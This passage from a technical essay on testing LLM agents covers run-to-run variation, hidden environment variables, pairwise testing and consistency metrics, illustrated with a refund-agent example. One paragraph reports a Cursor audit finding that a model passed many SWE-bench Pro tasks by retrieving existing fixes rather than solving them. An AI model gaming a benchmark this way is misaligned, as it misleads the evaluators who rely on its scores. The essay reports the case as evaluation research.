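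The refund agent's developer can do the same on a smaller scale. To learn whether saved notes affect escalation, the developer runs the kettle task with an empty memory and again with the note "this customer reports damaged goods", keeping the order, policy, message and tools the same. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, call this state fuzzing, and report that researchers have traced an agent's tendencies to its accumulated memory by comparing it with a control that had no memory.

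Each setting needs repeated runs, because chance alone can look like an effect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected.

It can also be hard to change only one thing. Richard and colleagues point out that changing the factor under test may also change what the agent retrieves. If the customer writes "faulty" instead of "cracked", the search might return the warranty page instead of the clause on damaged goods. Any difference in outcome could then come from the wording or from the retrieved page. If the developer only wants to know what happens to customers who write "faulty", the search can stay on, because the agent will retrieve the warranty page for them too. To find out why it happens, the developer has to repeat the trial with the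 same retrieved pages for both wordings.

### The variables nobody listed

A trial can hold every listed factor fixed and still give a misleading result. Waldek Mastykarz's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a test of whether coding agents would choose Microsoft's Azure cloud when the prompt named no provider. The test ran under a user account called "azureuser", so the word "azure" appeared in every file path and error message the agent saw. The agent chose Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether it preferred Azure or had followed the hint.

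The user name reached the model without anyone putting it in the prompt. It was part of the working directory's path, which the harness (the software around the model) adds to the model's instructions and which error messages repeat in full. The account doesn't report a second trial under a neutral name, the natural way to separate the two explanations.

Folder names caused similar trouble. When the path contained words such as "poc" (for "proof of concept") or "test", Microsoft's testers saw agents skip authentication and simplify error handling, as if the code were disposable. The testers also gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows, and several chose Microsoft's .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Mastykarz gives no run counts for any of these findings, so they are better evidence that such effects can occur than of how large they are. He adds that a specific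 prompt will usually override the hint, and that the path has more influence as the prompt becomes vaguer.

A refund agent could pick up the same kind of hint from its test data. If every test order belongs to "Test Customer" at an example.com address, the agent might be either more or less likely to pay than it would be with real customers.

Some hidden variables never appear as words in the context. A language server checks code as it is written, and an agent that receives its warnings can correct mistakes before the first build. A developer's laptop usually has one, but the stripped-down machine that runs the tests may not. Computing resources also affect results. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises work in which Anthropic ran one coding benchmark with six different resource allocations, and scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest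 and largest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before. Testing only "low" and "high" would have missed this change, which is a good reason to list more than two values in the register where possible.

Microsoft recommends fixing tool versions, running tests from a neutral path such as "/workspace/project", and storing an environment manifest with every result. The manifest lists the operating system, the language server's configuration, and the versions of the model, harness and tools. It misses some changes, because providers can update a model or harness without notice. Mastykarz argues that these updates affect the tests and the users equally, so they don't make test results differ from what users experience, though they can explain why scores change from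 one week to the next. This argument holds only while the tests are recent, because older results describe the model as it was when the tests were run.

### Why one factor at a time is not enough

The double refund after a timeout can depend on two factors occurring together. If the service pays and times out but the lookup is live, the agent sees the refund and stops. If the lookup returns old data but the service replies normally, the agent has its confirmation and doesn't check. The agent passes when each factor is tested alone, but pays twice when the service times out and the lookup returns old data.

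Trials that change one factor at a time from a normal baseline never combine two abnormal values, so they can't reveal this failure. Testing every combination would reveal it, but the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Pairwise testing is a compromise: every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. For the refund agent, four tests cover every pair of values across three two-valued factors.

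| Test | Refund service | Order lookup | Saved notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies normally | Live | None |
| 2 | Replies normally | Five minutes old | "Reports damaged goods" |
| 3 | Pays, then times out | Live | "Reports damaged goods" |
| 4 | Pays, then times out | Five minutes old | None |

Test 4 exposes the double payment. One-at-a-time testing would also have needed four tests, one for the baseline and one for each change, but would have covered only 9 of the 12 pairs. The difference grows with more factors. Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations and 54 pairs. Nine well-chosen tests cover all 54 pairs, but nine one-at-a-time tests cover only 30.

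A developer can't identify the cause of a failure in test 4 from that test alone, because it contains three pairs of factors. The developer can find the cause by rerunning the test with one factor at a time returned to normal. If the double payment disappears when either the service replies normally or the lookup is live, but remains when the saved note is present, then the first two factors cause it together.

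The case for testing pairs comes from conventional software. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a device that failed only when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) report that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. Studies cited by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) estimate that pairwise testing could identify anywhere from 50 to 97% of faults. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn did this work, reports that across thousands of failure reports, no failure involved more than six interacting variables.

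These findings may not carry over to agents. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argued in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that testing all combinations up to a certain size can be as good as testing everything, but only if the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and each variable has a small set of discrete values. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on sequence, and a customer can word her complaint in countless ways. Adding timing as a factor, with values such as "times out on the first refund call" and "times out on the second", helps a little. Pairwise testing can look for interactions in an agent with relatively few tests, but it can't show that none remain.

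*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) gives some direct evidence that an agent's components interact. It tested all 32 combinations of five optional components on 100 question-answering tasks. The agent scored 0.284 out of 1 with only the component labelled T, 0.217 with T and SR, and 0.212 with T and R. If the two losses added up, an agent with all three would score 0.145, but it scored 0.271. A developer who tried SR and R separately would have expected adding both to do serious harm. The result comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper warns that its statistical model of pairwise effects overfits the data, so the size of this interaction is uncertain.

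### A register for the refund agent

The register below has six entries, each marked with one of three words in the control column. "Fix" means the developer holds the source constant or removes its effect, "record" means the developer logs it because nobody can hold it constant, and "vary" means the tests cover its different values because customers will encounter them.

| Source | Possible values | Sign in the trajectory | Expected effect | Control | Test | Live signal |
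|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sampling | Look up, escalate, ask or deny | Different first actions from the same context | Some customers wait for staff | Record the model version and settings | Repeat the kettle task from an identical starting state | Share of runs that open with an escalation |
| Refund policy | 7-day or 30-day window; new wording | The policy call returns different text | The agent refuses claims it used to pay | Vary | Run the same claim under each version and check it against that version | Refusal rate after each policy edit |
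| Refund service | Pays and replies; pays and times out; never receives the request | "Timeout", or a second refund call | Two payments or none | Fix with one idempotency key per intended refund | Script timeouts before and after payment | Payments per approved refund |
| Age of order data | Live, or up to five minutes old | A lookup after payment shows no refund | The agent pays again | Fix by bypassing the cache before payment | Return an old record after a timeout | Lookups that disagree with the payment ledger |
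| Customer's wording | Wants a refund; wants a new kettle; unclear; mentions the crack late | A clarifying question, or a different remedy | She gets the wrong remedy | Vary | Present one case in several wordings and orders | Cases that customers reopen |
| Saved notes | None; "reports damaged goods"; an outdated note | A note in the starting context | Returning customers wait longer | Record each note and its origin | Run the task with no notes and with saved copies | Escalation rate with and without notes |

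The developer should fill in the expected effect before running the test, because a prediction written afterwards can only agree with the result. If the test then shows that the saved note makes no difference to escalation, the entry was wrong about the effect and the developer can correct it.

A control has to exist in every setting its entry covers. If a test environment bypasses the cache but the live agent still reads from it, the developer has fixed the source only in the tests, and the entry for live use should be "record" or "vary". *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between the elements a test holds fixed and those it varies. Under this scheme, a new model, temperature or prompt creates a new instance of the system under test, even if the developer regards it as the same agent. The register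 therefore needs a version number, and the developer should recheck every row when the model changes.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends replacing the model with fixed responses when testing how it works with other components, so that its behaviour is reproducible. For the refund service, the developer can script responses that always call the refund tool twice and then check that the customer receives £40. This tests the idempotency key every time, without waiting for the real model to retry. The approach can't test the rows for sampling or customer wording, because those tests depend on how the real model responds.

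### What developers test in practice

Open-source agent projects concentrate their tests on the parts around the model. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified 377 tests sampled from 39 agent frameworks and 382 sampled from 439 agent applications. Tools, parsers and similar resources accounted for 29.7% of the framework tests and 39.2% of the application tests. The model accounted for only 4.8% and 5.0%, and prompts for about 1%. In conventional machine-learning projects, the model typically takes 24–30% of the testing effort.

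According to the paper's abstract, tools and workflows together take more than 70% of the testing effort. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for frameworks, where the four most-tested components make up 65% of the tests.

Few projects used methods designed for random output. About 1% of the application tests used DeepEval, a tool in which another language model grades the answer, and fewer than 1% in either group controlled settings such as the temperature. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers prefer to test what they can control and observe, and that many accept the model's randomness as part of the system rather than a fault to test for. Cost may be another reason, since a grading model needs the whole context as well as the answer.

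For the refund agent, the typical project would have good tests for the refund service and perhaps the cache, but almost none for model sampling or prompt changes. The study covers unit tests, which check small pieces of code, so it may exaggerate the gap somewhat. A team might evaluate its model and prompts in separate benchmark runs that the researchers didn't count. But such runs protect the agent only if the team repeats them after a change. Hasan and colleagues recommend keeping a set of prompts with acceptable results and rerunning it whenever the provider updates the model.

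### The objection that nobody can enumerate an agent's behaviour

Testers usually divide the possible inputs into classes, try an example from each and assume that it represents the rest of its class. After reviewing 240 military testing practices, Richard and colleagues argue that agents undermine this method because an agent's boundary, inputs, actions, objective and state may all be too unstable to list or sample in the usual way.

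In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes reassigning military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another takes away the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who puts them in the same class and tries only one might never see the dangerous proposal. Testers can list the units and the data feeds, but not all the reassignments an agent could build from them.

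The inputs and the boundary can also change after testing. An agent chooses which sources to consult while running, so part of its input doesn't exist when the tester designs the test. Some systems can add tools or new subagents after deployment. In a multinational coalition, a new member might connect its own agent, with its own rules of engagement, and the tested list of components would immediately be out of date.

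This is a strong argument against trying to list everything an agent might do. With only four tools, the refund agent could make ten calls in more than a million (4¹⁰) different sequences. The register lists only the sources of variation. A slow database is one source whether it affects the second call or the ninth, so the developer can write one entry for it and test both points without having seen every route that could follow.

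Richard and colleagues similarly propose making narrower claims. Makers of automated vehicles declare the conditions in which a vehicle should work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, and then sample scenarios from those conditions. A tester of agents could likewise declare an operating space and claim coverage only of that space. For the refund agent, that space might cover orders under £200, requests in English, the four existing tools and the current refund policy. The software would pass anything else to a person.

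The reply works better for a shop than for an army. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that a contested battlefield is much harder to specify than a road, and that an adversary will look for whatever the declaration leaves out. A register can list "a new subagent joins" as a source, but nobody can tell from that entry what the subagent will do. The shop can forbid new tools until someone has tested them. The evidence for the objection is also limited, because Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and inferred most of the difficulties from the properties of agents and the published methods.

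### How surprises become entries

An incident can reveal an entry that nobody thought of, as with the relabelled orders. After the first wrong refund, the developer compares the trajectory with earlier runs on exchanged orders and finds that the label has changed from "exchanged" to "cancelled". As a control, the refund tool can check for a replacement shipment before it pays, and the new test runs the same case under both labels. For the live signal, the developer could count refunds on cancelled orders, but it would be better to count labels that are new to the software, because that would also catch the warehouse's next new label.

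Reading trajectories can uncover a source of variable behaviour before it harms anyone, even when the results look good. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, used another agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. Cursor found that in 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the agent had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed the code's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These figures are Cursor's own, and they don't show how much each change contributed because Cursor made both at once. But the audit identified two unlisted parts of the environment, code history and internet access, that testers can control.

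Exploratory tests are designed to find surprises. The UK framework has a principle called "Look for What Wasn't Intended", which it connects with unknown unknowns. For the refund agent, a tester might order two kettles and report one broken, write the complaint in Welsh, or rename a field in the order record. It is especially useful to change details that everyone believes are irrelevant, such as the customer's name, the folder or the time of day, because one of them may turn out to matter. Microsoft's advice to keep such details fixed serves a different purpose, which is to make it easier to compare two versions of an agent.

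Running more tests can reveal a source of variable behaviour only if its value changes between runs. If a developer runs a thousand tests under the name "azureuser", all thousand contain the same path. The agent may behave very consistently, but comparing the runs can't show that the path influenced it.

The developer also can't prove that the list is complete by testing every row. "All six entries tested" covers only the sources on the list, not those that nobody has found. Dobslaw and colleagues found the same problem in three popular open-source testing tools, which can generate many variations of an input but have no criterion for deciding when there are enough. The equations of the agent loop provide a complete list of categories, since every difference must enter through one of their terms. But one of those terms is E, the condition of the outside world, which is so broad that most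 of the work of identifying specific sources remains.

A developer can still track how often an incident requires a new row. If the last twenty incidents all matched existing rows, the register probably describes current conditions well, but it could be out of date as soon as the warehouse changes its labels again.

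## How much do agents vary, and when do their runs part?

An unchanged agent's benchmark score can vary by several percentage points between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the issue is resolved.

The researchers used three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, meaning the software that runs the agent loop. One was nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote themselves, and the other was R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview was trained. Each combination ran at the temperature the model's makers suggest and again at temperature 0, giving twelve configurations. Running each configuration ten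 times on each of 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Mean score (standard deviation) | Same at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
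| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% on R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, so a developer who ran it once could have reported either number.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six combinations and stayed the same in the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes things worse, but there is no sign at all that it helps. (Rounding and batching on the server still vary the output.)

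Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score, from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent and by even more on R2E-Gym. Chance can't explain an 11-point drop when the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points. Bjarnason and colleagues think random exploration helps this model find solutions, but they didn't test that explanation. The other two models lost little or nothing. Still, a developer who lowered the temperature to make this agent repeatable would have lost a third of its successes without reducing the spread.

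### What a total score conceals

A spread of a few points makes an agent look steadier than it is. The score adds up 500 tasks, so a task that one run gains and another that it loses cancel out. Suppose that task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the other tasks. The variance of the score over N tasks is then

Var(score) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at temperature 1, the standard deviation is 0.015 and N is 500, so the average value of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. Two runs get different results on a task with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so they disagree on roughly 22% of tasks, even if their total scores are only a point or two apart.

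This estimate comes from a rounded figure, but the direct counts are consistent with it. In five attempts, the agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time. The customer with the cracked kettle has one task, so variation on single tasks matters much more to her than variation in the total.

### The first different word

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token, starting after the shared instructions. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. Temperature 0 delayed the split by a sentence or two, but the trajectories were so long that the typical split still fell within the first 1%.

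In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were the same in both runs. At token 94, the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. It then searched a single file in the first run and the whole directory around that file in the second. In the first run, it put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the second it solved the task.

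The one-word difference may not have decided the outcome, because the first run still found the correct file and made its mistake later, when it inserted the code. The wider search may have led the second run to read the code more carefully, as Bjarnason and colleagues suggest, or the first run may have been unlucky at the last step. To find out, they would have to restart both runs many times from token 94 and compare the success rates. *Divergent Paths* did something like this for the final step of medical diagnoses and found that the last step alone could often change the result. With ten runs on each of 500 tasks, it also isn't hard to find a pair that starts alike and ends differently.

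Both scaffolds kept the whole conversation in the context, so the experiment leaves out any variation that comes from cutting or summarising old messages.

### Comparing tools and arguments

Runs can differ in wording and still make the same tool calls. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compares the calls directly. Six models each ran its 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, using tools with fixed responses, which produced 1,140 trajectories. The tasks included emailing a contact, finding a free hour in a calendar and valuing a shop's stock.

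The paper's first measure is tool-sequence similarity. It counts the edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) that turn one run's list of tool names into the other's:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer list

The second is argument consistency. An argument is a value that the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as an order number. At each step that both runs reach,

consistency = arguments the two calls share / distinct arguments in the two calls together

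Each measure is an average over all pairs of runs, and argument consistency is also an average over steps. If the runs call different tools at a step, the paper counts that step as 0. (Taken literally, its formula would give some credit to two different tools that both received the same order number. The example below uses the stated rule.)

Suppose that in run 1 the refund agent looks up order A173, reads the policy on "damaged goods", and issues a refund with three arguments: order A173, amount £40, reason "cracked". Run 2 calls the same three tools, but asks for the policy on "broken items" and gives the reason as "arrived damaged". The lists of tools are identical, so their similarity is 1. For the arguments, the lookup scores 1 because its only argument matches, and the policy call scores 0 because its only argument differs. The refund calls share two of their four distinct arguments,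 the order and the amount, so they score 2/4. The average argument score is (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5.

Two more runs show what the measures miss. Both are the same as run 1, except that run 3 reads the policy before it looks up the order and run 4 refunds £4.

| Compared with run 1 | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | The customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2: other wording | 1.00 | 0.50 | £40 |
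| Run 3: policy first | 0.33 | 0.33 | £40 |
| Run 4: wrong amount | 1.00 | 0.83 | £4 |

The only run that harms the customer is the most similar to run 1 when the two measures are combined. Neither measure accounts for which arguments matter or which steps can safely be reordered.

Across all tasks and models, mean tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90) and mean argument consistency was 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74). The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The paper concludes that agents reliably choose the same tools in the same order but vary in the arguments they give those tools.

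That is probably broadly right, but part of the gap comes from how the measures are defined. A change of tool lowers both measures, because it also sets the argument score for that step to zero, whereas a change of wording lowers only the argument score. The paper lists this overlap among its limitations. Free text also lowers the argument score, because two versions of an email body count as a complete mismatch even if they mean the same thing.

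The averages also combine models that differed widely. GPT-4.1-mini had a tool-sequence similarity of 0.92, while Llama 3.3 70B had only 0.71. Over ten runs of a task, Llama used an average of 3.3 different tool sequences, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the other five models.

### Vague requests

Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Argument consistency was 0.52 on these tasks, compared with 0.72 on the others, and tool-sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89.

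The paper therefore advises developers to make requests clearer before they consider switching models, because it finds that ambiguity has the stronger effect. This comparison is shaky because it uses two different statistics. The paper reports the effect of ambiguity as a difference of 0.74 standard deviations between vague and clear tasks, but the effect of model choice as the share of variance explained, which is 8%. With four vague tasks and fifteen clear ones, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations also explains about 8% of the variance, so the two matter about equally on this measure. The model may matter more than ambiguity for the choice of tools, where it explains 15% of the variance, largely because of Llama.

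The set also has no task that appears in both a vague and a clear version. Asking for help preparing for meetings is a different task from asking for a half-hour slot with Bob at 2pm on 2 March, and the agent's runs might vary more on the first however carefully the request was worded. The refund agent's developer could easily run the missing experiment by giving the agent two versions of the same case, one that says only "my order is wrong" and one that gives the order number and mentions the crack.

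### Does a steady route predict success?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* claims that variation in the tools an agent calls predicts failure, while variation in the arguments is "benign". The paper scored every run as correct or incorrect, and 77.1% were correct. It then split the combinations of model and task in half by tool-sequence similarity. In the high-similarity half, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the low-similarity half. Argument consistency had no significant correlation with correctness.

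If this held generally, a developer could estimate an agent's reliability without knowing the right answers. But some of the result comes from the scoring rules. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, and for at least one task it also had to call them in a set order. An agent that sometimes skips a required tool therefore scores lower on both similarity and correctness for the same reason. The circularity is only partial, because the rules accept any sensible approach to some of the vague tasks.

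The rules also checked important arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the date of a meeting, so a run that booked the wrong day would have failed. Some arguments therefore matter, and the paper's finding is better read as meaning that most of the variation was in those that don't, such as "Alice" instead of "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. For the refund agent, the amount matters but the reason for the refund doesn't, so a developer who assumed that all variation in arguments was "benign" would wrongly accept run 4.

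The finding about arguments is uncertain. The correlation between argument consistency and correctness was 0.12, and the reported p-value implies about 75 data points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.34. The correlation for tool-sequence similarity was 0.32, which lies inside that interval, so the data don't rule out that the two measures predict success equally well.

Finally, the comparison is between combinations of model and task, so a hard task may lead an agent both to try different tools and to fail, without either causing the other. *Capable but Unreliable* avoids this problem by holding the model and task fixed, and it too links failure to unusual tools. This makes the claim about tools more believable but provides no evidence for the claim about arguments.

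### When the route varies and the answer doesn't

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* had already linked inconsistency to failure in agents that answer questions by searching for information. According to the summary in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, these agents followed 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs. That is close to the 1.6 to 3.3 for the office tasks, although the search agents had fewer kinds of action available.

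An experiment at IBM shows that the link can disappear. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculator agent, built on GPT-4o, that breaks an expression into parts, plans the order of operations and carries them out. The agent worked through 50 examples five times each. The researchers drew each run as a graph of its tasks and counted the changes needed to turn one graph into another. They report the variation as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

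| Coefficient of variation | Arithmetic expressions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of the run | 63% | 64% |
| Calls to the model | 45% | 43% |
| Cost | 43% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 19% |

The 63% measures how widely the runs spread relative to their average, not the share of runs that took another route. The routes varied just as much for expressions such as 10/([9*(6-5)]+8)-(3+7) as for word problems about planting trees, yet accuracy varied only for the word problems. A long expression can be split up in many ways that all give the same value, but a run that misreads a word problem will get the wrong answer by any route.

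This fits the office tasks better than it may seem to, because the routes that failed there tended to lack a tool that the task needed. Apparently none of the calculator's routes through an expression left out anything that mattered. A developer who sees only the number of different routes can't tell these two situations apart, and so doesn't know whether to worry.

The variation affects cost and waiting time even when every answer is right. If the average expression took 20 calls to the model, a coefficient of variation of 45% would mean a standard deviation of 9 calls. In the same paper's survey of 38 practitioners, about 80% agreed that the unpredictable flow of these systems is a major challenge.

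### How early is early?

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 60% of first differences between runs came in the first two steps, but the runs were so short that this is no more than we would expect if first differences were spread evenly. Easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and hard ones 3.0. If the first difference in a three-call run were equally likely to fall on any call, it would fall on one of the first two 67% of the time. The 60% figure therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that variation is concentrated early in a run, which is its reason for proposing to watch the first two calls.

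Longer runs give a better test. In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 120 real bugs from large systems that run across many computers. The agent reads the bug report and the code and names the lines responsible, but doesn't have to fix them. For three models, the researchers compared how three attempts at each bug began.

| Model | Bugs where the first five commands differed | Bugs where the first source file differed |
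|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 120 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 120 of 120 | 32 of 120 |

Under one definition, attempts at the same bug always diverged within five commands. But that definition counts swapping the order of two commands or changing a minor option, so it includes many differences that don't matter. The other definition counts only whether the agent began by reading a different part of the program, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. Under that definition, attempts diverged within five commands for about a quarter of the bugs.

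An early choice can matter a lot when the agent has to search for evidence. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, the decisive clue was an error message in a log file. The agent opened that file early in both the successful and the failed attempts. In the successful ones it searched the file for the word "Exception", whereas in the failed ones it read particular lines or searched for messages about how the servers elect a leader. There it found other, temporary errors that led it to a different explanation.

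Jiang and colleagues use the term "tunnel vision" for agents' tendency to settle on the first plausible explanation and rarely look elsewhere. They measured this in 124 attempts by checking whether any file in the final diagnosis was among the first two source files the agent had opened. At least one was in 98 attempts, and 71 of those succeeded. Only 9 of the other 26 attempts did.

Agents that start in the right place succeed 72% of the time, against 35% for those that don't. It is less clear whether agents get stuck where they start. An agent that opens the right file first has no reason to look elsewhere, so many of the 98 attempts just began in the right file. Harder bugs would also make both a good start and a correct answer less likely. A stronger test would deliberately start agents in the wrong file and count how many reach the right one.

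### Are newer agents steadier?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that have since been replaced. The calculator ran on GPT-4o. The office tasks used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3. Bjarnason and colleagues used three coding models from 2025. The exact figures are unlikely to apply to an agent built today, although nothing about how the runs diverged depends on those models.

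Jiang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with three attempts at each bug. They scored each attempt by the share of faulty code blocks it found, and called a bug "flaky" if this share differed by more than 0.2 between attempts.

| Model | Faulty blocks found | Flaky bugs, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8% | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 23 |
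| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.0% | 33 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 36 |
| o4-mini | 42.1% | 33 |

The best model has the fewest flaky bugs, and o4-mini, the oldest in the table, has more than twice as many. But a more able model isn't always more stable. GPT-5.2-Codex found far fewer of the faulty blocks than Claude Opus 5.5 but had the same number of flaky bugs. The gap between 14 and 19 is also small enough to be due to chance.

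Three attempts will miss much of the instability. If an agent finds the fault in 90% of its attempts at a bug, all three attempts will agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and the bug will look stable. The true number of bugs on which GPT-6 Astra's answers vary is therefore probably well above 14.

Vague bug reports seem to make newer agents flakier too. GPT-5.5 was flaky on 12 of the 42 bugs whose reports neither named any of the responsible code nor showed where the program crashed. When the report named the faulty function but still gave no crash location, it was flaky on 2 of 16. These numbers are small, but they agree with the results for vague office requests and word problems, which come from other models and quite different work.

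### Disagreement from a shared history

All of these measures compare whole runs, or their beginnings, from the original request. A developer may also want to know how unsettled the agent is at a particular moment, for instance just after the refund service has timed out. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure for this. It takes one history (all the messages, calls and results so far), imagines two independent continuations, and adds up how much they are likely to disagree:

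U(s) = E[d(a₀, a₀′) + γ d(a₁, a₁′) + γ² d(a₂, a₂′) + …]

Here s is the shared history, and aₜ and aₜ′ are the actions in the two continuations t steps later. The distance d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if their relation is unclear. The discount γ, set at 0.8, makes later disagreements count for less. E is the average over all possible pairs of continuations.

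Because no term is negative, U is at least as large as the expected disagreement at the first step. If U is 0.1, the two next actions contradict each other at most 10% of the time. The researchers also prove that when U is below 0.25, at least 1 − 2U of the probability must lie on a single group of equivalent actions, or 80% when U is 0.1. With Hydari and Iqbal's invented probabilities for the refund agent, two runs start with different actions about 53% of the time. If every such difference counts as a contradiction, U is at least 0.53 at the start of the run, so the 1 − 2U guarantee doesn't apply.

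Nobody can compute U exactly, because that would require every possible continuation. The researchers collected repeated runs of the same tasks, had GPT-4.1 judge whether the actions at each step agreed, and trained a small neural network to predict the total from the history alone. The trained network can give an estimate at any point during a run.

GPT-4.1, used as the judge, labelled two uses of the same tool with different arguments contradictory in 93.9% of cases, and two different tools contradictory in every case. This strictness catches the £4 refund, but it also penalises harmless changes, particularly changes of order, because the method pairs actions by position. In the paper's example, a travel agent books a hotel and then a flight in one run, and the flight and then the hotel in another. Both runs end with the same confirmation, but the first two steps count as contradictions,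 for a total of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

In the shop where escalating first blocks the refund, the first two steps of the two runs again contribute 1.8 to the score. The total rises to about 2.4 only because one run's closing message announces a refund and the other's announces a delay. Most of the score therefore comes from the change of order, even though that change blocked the refund here and was harmless in the other case.

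The researchers then used the estimate as a training signal, rewarding models for low expected disagreement. They tested this on ToolSandbox, a set of general tasks such as managing a calendar, and on the airline tasks of Tau2-Bench. Their main outcome, the coefficient of variation in how quickly runs of the same task made progress, fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was from 0.90 to 0.44, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ToolSandbox. Average progress by the end of the task improved in all eight.

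The exception was the 7-billion-parameter version on Tau2-Bench, where variation rose from 0.78 to 0.89. When GPT-4.1 judged the disagreement between those runs directly, it also found no improvement (0.873 before training and 0.875 after). On ToolSandbox, disagreement between the same model's runs fell by half, but the share of runs that fully completed the task also fell, from 29.7% to 25.0%, while average progress rose slightly.

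These are small models, and the Qwen2.5 results come from eight tasks per benchmark with eight trials each, so a single task can move the averages, as one airline task did. Its mean progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 after training, which matches three successes in eight trials before and one in eight after. The standard deviation also fell, from 0.518 to 0.354, because the agent failed more consistently. The coefficient of variation doubled because the mean fell proportionally more than the standard deviation.

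Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. A refund agent that turned down every customer in the same words would have a U of 0. They think their training avoided this because it started from agents that could already do some of the work, and suggest that weaker agents would also need a reward for getting the task right.

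## How can a test tell whether different routes reach the same goal?

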